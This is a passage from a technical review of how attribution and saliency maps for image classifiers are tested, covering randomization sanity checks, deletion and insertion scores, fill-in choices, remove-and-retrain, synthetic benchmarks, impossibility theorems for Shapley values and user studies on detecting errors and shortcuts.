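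Two other methods multiply gradients by pixel values. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but so many values had changed sign that the correlation with the original map fell to zero. A person comparing the maps by eye could have missed this.

Adebayo and colleagues mostly tested gradient-based methods. Occlusion, LIME and RISE would almost certainly pass their parameter-randomization test, because they calculate their maps entirely from the classifier's outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists all three as having implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every image get the same map, even if they work differently inside. If randomizing the parameters changes the outputs for the altered images, the map changes too. LIME is a partial exception because its software divides the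 image into superpixels before running the classifier, so the outlines of objects can remain in a map whose coefficients have become meaningless.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) ran the layer-by-layer test on maps made by masking. As expected, the maps became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomized. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can change whenever the classifier does and still mostly reflect how the classifier reacts to black squares.

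### When a good map should stay the same

A failed randomisation test is also hard to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may therefore respond to the digit, as a trained network should, so the two networks' maps can look alike even when the method works properly. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one object near the centre, may have the same problem.

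Yona and Greenfeld separated the effect of the method from that of the images by designing a task in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would produce. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. On this task, the Guided BackProp maps of the trained and random networks were clearly different. Because the evidence is only example maps, it does not show how often Guided BackProp is right, but it shows that one failed test is not enough to reject a method.

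Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. They began with conflicting results for Guided BackProp, which did badly in randomisation tests but clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and compared the effect with the map.

Part of the explanation is the way researchers compare maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which for matching patches A and B of two maps is

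[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If one map is pure noise, σ_AB is zero on average. With variances of 0.05 and a typical C₂ of 0.0009, the second factor is then about 0.009. Low similarity counts as a good result in this test, so random noise scores very well. A RISE map made with too few masks would have the same advantage. A fairer test would also measure how much two maps of the same unaltered network differ.

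The other problem is that randomising a network's upper layers leaves its lower layers intact. Binder and colleagues write the classifier as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the randomised upper layers. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g does, so a faithful map should give the lake no importance before or after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that carry information past individual layers preserved even more of the original network's behaviour. Randomising one late layer left the new class scores correlated with the old ones, and the maps stayed largely the same, as faithful maps should.

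### Removing what the map marks

Removal tests use the trained classifier without altering it. If p(t) is the probability of the class after the tester has removed the top-ranked fraction t of the pixels, the deletion score is the area under the curve,

∫₀¹ p(t) dt.

The insertion score is the corresponding area when the tester adds pixels instead of removing them. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

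Evaluating a removal-based explanation by removing parts of the image is partly circular. If occlusion and the deletion test both use black squares, the map will give the highest ranks to the squares that disrupt the classifier most, and the test will then measure the same disruption.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of what replaces deleted pixels can decide which explanation method scores best, even for a linear classifier f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Replacing pixel i with zero removes its contribution, wᵢxᵢ, from the output. Occlusion and RISE rank pixels by this quantity, so they achieve the best possible deletion score. If the tester adds random noise to the pixels instead, the effect depends on wᵢ alone, and gradient saliency and SmoothGrad achieve the best score.

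Real networks had the same problem. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the deletion rankings depended heavily on the fill-in. The insertion rankings were steadier. But insertion starts from an image of pure fill-in, and 80% of the score accumulated while the images were still very unlike the training data. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal, even if it does not find the evidence for the class.

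*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that neither score measures whether a map distinguishes between similar classes. A map that marks a dog's whole head may score well for "Pomeranian" without showing why the classifier did not choose another small, fluffy breed.

### Forty versions of one test

The dog example shows how a bad fill-in can produce a good deletion score. Suppose the tester removes the left eye, the right eye and the grass, in that order, and the fill-in only removes evidence. The probabilities of "dog", starting with the intact image, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.5. In the opposite order, the average is 0.7. If the fill-in is instead so strange that hiding any region lowers the probability to 0.1, every order averages 0.3, which is a better score but no longer depends on the map.

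In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) combined five fill-ins, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank the same standard methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. A researcher who wanted to promote a particular method could have picked a set-up that favoured it.

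To identify unreliable set-ups, Blücher and colleagues remove regions in random order and average the probability of the original class over the removal steps. They call this average the Reference-Out-of-Model-Scope score, or R-OMS. In the dog example, it is 0.63 with the good fill-in and 0.3 with the bad one. A low score means that the probability of the original class falls quickly whichever regions the tester removes. In the set-ups with the lowest scores, random rankings consistently beat the established methods.

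Fill-ins from a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content, had the highest reliability scores. Patches from other training photographs looked natural on their own but scored badly because they didn't match the rest of the image. Plain patches that disrupted the standard ResNet50's predictions did not affect a version trained on heavily altered photographs. Because a fill-in's effect also depends on how the classifier was trained, a person cannot judge a fill-in just by looking at it.

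Diffusion models are slow, so Blücher and colleagues also propose a faster alternative, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). It is the average probability when the least important regions are removed first, minus the average when the most important are removed first. In the dog example, this is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 with the good fill-in and zero with the bad one. Across the 40 set-ups, SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements mostly concerned the weaker methods. Picard and colleagues tried more methods and fill-ins and found that SRG did not fully solve the problem.

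Perturbation methods did well by this measure. With 25 regions, Shapley values scored 0.47 when the map and the test both filled hidden regions by extending the surrounding pixels. Hiding one region at a time scored 0.33. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, scored 0.35 with a single backward pass. Gradient saliency scored 0.25, or 0.30 when averaged over noisy copies of the image.

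The Shapley values had an advantage because they used the same fill-in as the test. When Blücher and colleagues calculated them with the dataset's average colour instead, the score fell to 0.40, which was still higher than LRP's, so the shared fill-in explains only part of the lead. Shapley values are also calculated by removing whole regions, as in the test, so the score mainly shows that they predict the effects of removing regions well. It cannot show that the classifier uses the same regions in the same way when nothing is missing.

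### Real maps and random maps

Any test of faithfulness should at least separate a real map from a random one. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* checked whether common removal tests do this on ResNet-50, VGG, AlexNet and a vision transformer, and they often failed. Deleting pixels did not clearly separate real maps from random ones on any of the four networks. Replacing pixels with an average colour failed on the three convolutional networks, and blurring failed on AlexNet.

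These tests also ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks. SmoothGrad maps mark pixels scattered across the image, and changing scattered pixels can disrupt a network whether or not they contain evidence. The paper's alternative test repaints the marked area to look like the classifier's second-choice class. It ranked Grad-CAM or another smoother method first and separated real maps from random ones more clearly. Its rankings also agreed better with human preferences, though people may prefer maps that look sensible over maps that are faithful.

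The methods in this comparison used gradients or attention, so the results are weak evidence about LIME or RISE maps. But they show that a small lead on a deletion test may mean nothing unless the researchers also report a random map's score.

### Removing and retraining

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids testing a classifier on images unlike its training data. The tester makes maps for the training images, removes the top-ranked pixels from every image, and trains new classifiers on what remains. If the maps marked important pixels, the new classifiers should be much less accurate. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*, accuracy fell steeply as more of the masking maps' top-ranked pixels were removed.

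But ROAR measures whether information about the class remains in the images, not which information the original classifier used. Suppose the original classifier recognises dogs only by the left eye, and a perfect map marks that eye. When the eye is removed, a new classifier can learn to use the right eye and be just as accurate, so the perfect map fails the test. A map that marks the whole dog would pass, even though the original classifier ignored most of it.

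The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole is good evidence of a dog. Blücher and colleagues saw a related effect in their tests, where regions that followed object outlines helped the classifier recognise images when the fill-ins were plain. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a new classifier for each method and each amount of removal.

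### Images with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing images so that they know what the classifier has to use. In one of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, each image contained a handwritten digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, both to 99% accuracy, so the correct maps for the two networks differ even for the same image. In another task, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Gradient saliency and Guided BackProp marked the right object in the paper's examples.

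FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds that Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets researchers redraw a bird without its beak, so they don't have to fill in the missing area. Nishankar and colleagues list it as covering gradient, Grad-CAM-type and perturbation methods, on both convolutional networks and standard vision transformers. CLEVR-XAI, a similar test with computer-generated scenes, covers only gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods, on convolutional networks.

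To test the maps with a planted shortcut, a researcher adds a small mark to every training image of one class, checks that the classifier has learned to rely on it, and then looks for the mark in the maps. The identification codes on scanned documents were a natural shortcut, and LIME often missed them. The tennis ball on a black background was a simpler test with a known answer.

Tests with a known answer depend on the network having learned the intended cue. The network for the paired photographs was right about 77% of the time, and the correct map is unknown for the pairs it got wrong. A network may also learn a cue that the designers overlooked. These tests also favour compact evidence, such as a beak or a mark in the corner. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that the signs of an AI-generated picture are spread through its texture, so success on FunnyBirds may be weak evidence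 about maps of a classifier that detects such pictures.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues also tested the quality of maps of ordinary photographs in their August 2026 benchmark, which covered ResNet-50 and seven transformers. Besides running time, they used five measures:

- The pointing game counts how often the most important pixel lies inside a box around the object.
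- Maximum sensitivity measures how much the map changes after a small change to the image.
- Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the total importance of those pixels.
- The faithfulness estimate removes pixels in successive groups and makes a similar comparison.
- Sparseness measures how concentrated the map is.

The table gives each perturbation method's result on ResNet-50, followed by its average over the seven transformers.

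| Measure | Occlusion | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.95, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.86 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.94, 1.01 | 0.33, 0.28 | 1.31, 1.85 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | −0.007, 0.018 | −0.003, −0.008 | 0.013, −0.006 |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.160, 0.067 | 0.170, 0.100 | 0.015, −0.078 |
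| Sparseness | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.83 |

RISE had the best average rank for stability among the methods that work on every network. Its maps were also by far the most diffuse, and a nearly even map has little detail that can change when the image does. LIME's maps were the most concentrated and among the least stable.

Faithfulness correlation was uninformative in this set-up. Every method scored close to zero on every network, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each trial removed only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, so any change in the output may have had little to do with the map. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, which they took mostly from the standard software.

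LIME's negative faithfulness estimates may be partly an effect of the benchmark. Nishankar and colleagues replaced every value in a map with its absolute value before scoring, so a superpixel that lowers the class score counts as strongly as one that raises it. This affects LIME because it often gives negative coefficients. The differences between methods on this measure were also not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

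In the pointing game, a random point lay inside the object's box 61% of the time, because the objects were large and central. Eight of the 11 methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 in this game. Grad-CAM scored perfectly on three transformers, but its scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60 on a stricter measure, the share of a map's total importance that falls within the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues did not calculate this share for perturbation methods. Both measures also assume that the classifier uses the object, so a faithful map should score badly if the classifier recognises cows by the grass.

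The benchmark's main finding is that a method's rank on one network poorly predicts its rank on another. The methods' pointing-game rankings on the eight networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than choosing a point at random. LIME scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on all eight networks, while occlusion ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. The networks also differed in size, so their design may not explain all of the variation.

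Much of the evidence for popular methods comes from ResNet-50 and older convolutional networks, so it may not apply to newer classifiers. Nishankar and colleagues' conclusion that slow methods offer little practical gain also calls for caution, because it depends heavily on the pointing game, a test that Grad-CAM's large central patches pass easily.

### Silicon wafers and factory products

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, May 2026) tested maps on two inspection tasks. In the first, the classifier identified the pattern of defects in small diagrams of silicon wafers, where each point shows whether a chip works. In the second, it judged whether products and materials, such as metal nuts and leather, were defective from photographs. The paper compared RISE with a method suited to the design of each of four networks. It used Grad-CAM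 for three of them and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Network | Wafers: usual method | Wafers: RISE | Products: usual method | Products: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
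| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

RISE was far better on the wafers and usually far worse on the products. The wafer test suited RISE because both hid pixels by setting them to zero. Zero is also a natural value in these diagrams, where it means there is no chip at that point. When Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with blur for the usual methods, ViT-Tiny's score went from 0.221, the best of the four, to 0.693, the second worst.

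They suspected that RISE's grid of 8 by 8 cells was too coarse for small defects in the product photographs, so they tried finer ones. A grid of 16 by 16 made the deletion score worse for all four networks, and a grid of 32 by 32 improved on the original score only for ResNet18, at 0.839. They tested the finer grids on 50 photographs instead of 200, so small differences mean little, but there was no reliable improvement. Coarse cells may still have been a problem. The main experiment used 4,000 masks, fewer than half the number that Sakowicz found necessary for such fine grids, so a shortage of masks may have offset any benefit from the finer cells.

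RISE did better on other measures. Its maps overlapped the actual defects more than Grad-CAM's did on three of the four networks, and its insertion scores were better on two. The results may differ because a blacked-out patch in a photograph of a metal nut looks like damage. If so, the classifier would keep predicting "defective" however many pixels the tester deleted, and its predictions would also give RISE little useful information for making the map.

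### Bad maps or bad tests?

A map can score poorly because the map is wrong or because the test is flawed, and telling which requires evidence that doesn't depend on the part in doubt. On the wafers, Grad-CAM's deletion scores for ResNet18 and DenseNet121 were about the same as those from removing pixels in random order. The fill-in could have caused this, since ResNet18 ranked first when the testers used blur. But ResNet18's Grad-CAM maps had almost the same patch in the upper left corner for every wafer, whatever the defect, and their average correlation with the positions of the defects was only 0.04. A network can hardly distinguish nine patterns using the same corner each time, so in this case the maps were wrong.

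The maps also failed when LIME missed the codes and when the occlusion maps of the tennis ball were blank. We can tell because the researchers knew what the maps should have shown. The noise in RISE and Kernel SHAP maps made with too few runs is also a failure of the maps, and anyone can detect it by making the same map twice.

The near-zero faithfulness correlations in the August benchmark are a failure of the test, which could not separate any of the methods. Deletion tests in which random rankings score best also fail as tests. A score on either kind of test is no reason to trust or reject a map. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studied classifiers of satellite and aerial images, first checked how reliable the measures were, then used only the most reliable ones to choose among methods, including occlusion and LIME.

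The cause of RISE's poor deletion scores on the factory products is unclear, because black patches affected both the maps and the test. Repeating both with realistic, undamaged material in place of the black patches would help show whether the maps or the test caused the poor scores.

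## What can a person conclude from a map?

People use attribution maps to predict how a classifier will treat new images, to catch its mistakes, or to find out whether it relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Automatic faithfulness tests do not measure success at any of these uses. Mathematical results and experiments with people provide more direct evidence about these tasks.

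### One score, two behaviours

Suppose that a classifier's score depends on the brightness z of one region, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that the brightness in the photograph is 0.8. Two classifiers use the brightness differently:

f_A(z) = z

f_B(z) = z − 0.05 · sin(20π(z − 0.8)).

Classifiers A and B both give the photograph a score of 0.8. If the fill-in brightness is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, both scores average 0.5, so the region's Shapley value is 0.3 for both. But brightening the region slightly raises A's score and lowers B's, because their slopes at 0.8 are 1 and about −2.1. A person therefore can't tell from the Shapley value whether brightening the region will raise or lower the score.

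A Shapley value of zero can also mislead, because a region can have that value even when the classifier uses it. For classifier A, the region's value is zero in a photograph where the brightness is 0.5.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the fill-ins. Linearity concerns classifiers whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each region:

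f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

For such a classifier, a linear method calculates each region's score from that region's function alone. The two properties together force region i's score to equal fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the fill-ins. The score therefore contains no information about how fᵢ behaves near xᵢ.

The theorems also require a "moderately rich" class of models, flexible enough to include pairs like A and B. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

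Consider any rule that uses the scores to decide whether a classifier has a certain behaviour, such as an output that rises when a region gets brighter. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the behaviour is present, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when it is absent. For the least favourable models in the class,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Random guessing does just as well, because a biased coin that gives "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The result applies to describing a model's behaviour near an input, identifying features the model should not rely on, and finding which change to an input would change the decision.

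These are worst-case results, so they do not prove that Shapley values are useless for a particular trained network. But the map cannot show whether the network is one of the bad cases, so a user needs some other reason to believe that it is not.

### Asking the classifier directly

Anyone who wants to know whether brightening a region raises the score can brighten it and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods once the user has defined the question.

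In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a query of this kind to check whether a network relied on a hospital tag. They added the tag to X-rays that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then measured what share moved to the class associated with the tag. They counted a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. Testing about 400 X-rays would estimate this share to within five percentage points, with fewer runs of the network than one LIME map takes by default.

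The query works because it measures the behaviour in question, while a Shapley value combines the effects of many different changes into one number. But someone has to think of the tag before running the query, whereas a map is attractive mainly because it might reveal a problem nobody has thought to test.

### Which maps the theorems cover

The theorems cover Shapley values when the fill-in does not depend on the visible part of the image, as with a fixed colour or content drawn at random from other photographs. They also cover integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Running Kernel SHAP for longer does not avoid the problem. Shapley values based on inpainting are different because the inpainted content depends on neighbouring regions, and a region can receive credit for what its neighbours reveal.

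The theorems do not cover LIME, RISE, occlusion or optimised masks, because these methods' scores do not generally add up in the required way. They do not cover SmoothGrad either, though its gradients do at least measure the classifier's behaviour near the image.

A removal method can be unreliable even if the theorems don't cover it. Occlusion and the image version of LIME run the classifier only on images in which each region is either original or replaced. Two classifiers that give the same outputs for all these images get the same map, even if they respond differently to a slightly brighter region. If the fill-in is black, classifiers A and B above also have the same occlusion score, since both output 0.8 for the original brightness and 0 for black.

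### Predicting the classifier's output

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps help people predict what a classifier will do. The study recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of generally eye-catching areas, made without using the classifier.

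The experiment had three tasks. In the first, the classifier separated huskies from wolves using backgrounds such as snow and grass. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that non-botanists find hard to tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which a standard ResNet50 had misclassified. The table gives participants' accuracy over the three rounds relative to the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit.

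| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Maps helped on the first task. By the last round, participants who had seen occlusion maps predicted 78.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. On the leaves, the improvement from occlusion maps was not statistically significant, and no method helped with the foxes.

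Better deletion scores were not associated with better predictions, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. The experiment used older networks and only two classes at a time, but it shows that a method that is useful for one task can be useless for another.

### Where but not what

Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they showed where the evidence was but not what it was. Both species have ears, and marking the ears does not show whether their width, shape or colour mattered. Snow and grass, by contrast, look so different that marking the background is almost a complete explanation.

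To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the marked areas looked in the two classes. The maps helped less when these areas looked more similar. The correlation was strong, but it came from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

A map over a zebra has the same limitation, because hiding the zebra removes its stripes, outline and colours together. The drop in the score cannot show which of them the classifier used. Smaller regions do not help, because every patch of striped skin has both a pattern and a colour. An analyst could instead change one property at a time, for example by painting out the stripes while keeping the outline, or by adding stripes to a photograph of a horse.

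*Do you see what I see?* (Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues, 2025) discusses an extreme case, the optical illusion that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The same lines form the duck's bill and the rabbit's ears, so a map for "duck" and a map for "rabbit" could be identical and both be correct.

Newen and colleagues used image-generating versions of ChatGPT to make a dataset of pictures, each combining two animals. In their examples, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked similar areas for both animals, and one map for "bear" marked the rabbit's head. An automatic method for finding concepts also had trouble and did not identify the direction of the animal's gaze. These examples do not show how often such failures happen.

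When the researchers marked the animal's eye in the pictures, or drew an arrow along its gaze, the accuracy of networks trained on those pictures rose by more than 20%. Random marks did not have this effect. The result shows that eyes and gaze are useful for the task, but not that a network trained on unmarked pictures uses them.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis covering several of the methods described above, draws a similar conclusion from tests with users. Attribution maps were enough for users to find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Fel therefore turned to methods that try to identify what a network has detected as well as where.

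### Catching mistakes

A map might help a person notice when a classifier is wrong, even if it doesn't show exactly what the classifier used. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a ResNet-34's labels were correct. All participants saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw one kind of map, while others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The test images included many that the classifier had mislabelled, as well as images with tiny changes made to fool it. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

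| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Optimised masks of fixed area | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the maps did not differ significantly, including the one that had nothing to do with the classifier. On dog breeds, people were significantly worse at spotting mistakes with optimised masks than with confidence alone. Showing people similar training images helped on ImageNet but hurt on dog breeds, possibly because most participants could not distinguish the breeds in the examples either.

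The maps look better when the results reflect how often each type of unaltered image occurs in practice. On ImageNet, with this adjustment, people who saw only confidence scores judged 84.8% of the labels correctly, and the best map raised this to 88.8%. But maps made without the classifier also brought people well above the 80.8% that the classifier's confidence achieved without a human, so some of the benefit may come from directing attention to the main object. On dogs, people with maps did worse than the confidence score alone.

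In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants in total. They tested Grad-CAM and three kinds of classifier designed to be easier to explain, but no perturbation method. When Grad-CAM accompanied a bird classification, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. The explanations evidently did little to make them doubt the incorrect predictions.

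In a harder test, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species, without the species' names, and chose the species they thought was correct. They were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier's prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. Participants still valued the explanations enough to say that, on average, they would prefer a classifier without them only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

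### X-rays from a new hospital

Medical classifiers often make different mistakes at a new hospital, which is when a warning from a map would be most valuable. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both networks at that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, examining 303,768 decisions per network.

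They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, rather than asking doctors to read the maps. The measure is the share of importance inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If implausible maps indicate mistakes, this ratio should be lower for false alarms than for correct findings.

The maps usually did not separate correct findings from false ones. For the convolutional network at the original hospital, the measure scored 0.484 with Grad-CAM maps, where 0.5 is chance, while the network's confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, the map measure rose to 0.618, but confidence reached 0.685. LIME and SHAP maps of the same network also scored near or below chance at the original hospital and somewhat above it in Hanoi.

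Combining the maps with confidence scores did not help either. The researchers fitted a combined warning score at the original hospital, where findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi the relationship reversed, so adding the maps made the warnings for the convolutional network worse. Keeping only the more confident half of the network's positive findings in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

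The measure is crude, since more than 97% of the convolutional network's maps for positive findings already favoured the chest. A radiologist could notice that a map marked the wrong part of a lung. But Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which clinicians saw explanations from a systematically biased model, and the explanations did not offset the harm the model caused.

Medical specialists disagree about how much explanations should count. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) describe a panel of 37 experts that rated accuracy and reliable performance on new data as essential for AI tests of tissue samples, but explanations only as recommended. Innani and colleagues do not consider explanations strictly necessary in every case, but see them as an important source of trust, especially for high-stakes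 decisions.

### What recent user studies measure

Trust is easy to measure, but it can rise even when understanding doesn't improve. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether gradient maps were sufficient and whether the maps made them trust the classification. High ratings would show that the students liked the maps, as the participants in HIVE did.

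Other recent experiments have right and wrong answers but test something narrower than whether people understand the classifier. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from a heat map and a partly hidden image. A correct answer shows that a person can recognise the object from the visible part, which may not have been enough for the classifier. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants chose which object in a photograph a map referred to. They could answer correctly if the map marked the right object, even if it didn't show which property of the object mattered.

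*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is closer to Colin and colleagues' test. Its participants learned to predict a simulated AI's decisions from heat maps that overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. This design can measure how much errors in a map affect people's predictions, but the study used graphs of values over time instead of images.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

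Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user has not thought of. They added the tag "MGH" to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained networks that relied on the tag to estimate bone age. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and also used stripes and blurred backgrounds as shortcuts. The maps came from gradient saliency and three related methods, not from perturbation methods.

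For tagged hand X-rays, the maps of networks that relied on the tag were quite similar to an ideal map marking only the tag (scores of 0.65 to 0.81). But the maps of normal networks also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same X-rays, so a visible tag can appear in the map of a network that ignores it. On X-rays without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that a network relied on it, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

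The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Only the group given both a warning and a concept-based explanation rejected it.

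Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure of how well different types of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some types may do this effectively.

### When maps do expose a fault

In one of the best-known successes, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a husky and wolf classifier relied on snow, and their participants became better at recognising the problem after seeing the maps. The snow was visible, occupied a distinct part of the picture, and was something people already knew was not part of a wolf. It also appeared in many photographs, so the pattern did not depend on one noisy map.

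The hospital tag had similar advantages once the researchers knew to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to make maps of images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the class associated with it. A map of an untagged X-ray, or for another class, may not show the shortcut.

Comparing the maps of two networks helps to rule out false alarms. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images with a small marker in one corner. Its gradient saliency maps peaked in that corner on 96% of marked images, and its Grad-CAM maps did so on all of them. The maps of a network trained without the marker rarely peaked there. On images without the marker, the first network's Grad-CAM maps still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, and its gradient saliency maps did so 56% of the time. A map can therefore highlight the location of a shortcut that is absent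 from the image, but the viewer still has to work out why an empty corner matters. Removing the marker gave more direct evidence of the shortcut, as the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 63%.

Shortcuts are harder to find when they are rare or appear in different places. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each photograph into labelled segments and calculates the average importance of each one. A table of these averages can show that the same kind of object is important in many photographs, even when its position varies. In tests on altered ImageNet photographs and a dataset of human actions, this exposed shortcuts that were present in only a small fraction of the images. The method needs a segment to label, so it would be poorly suited to shortcuts that affect the whole picture, such as a slight blur or a change in colour.

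## How do concept-level explanations work, from one image to a whole dataset?

A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary attribution map marks part of the picture but doesn't explain why that part looked like a shovel. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) traced the mistake to two concepts: dirt, which appears in many photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway.

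A concept here is a property, such as "striped", "harbour" or "dirt", that a person can recognise in many different pictures. A concept-level explanation estimates how much such properties affected the classifier's output.

### Segments or directions

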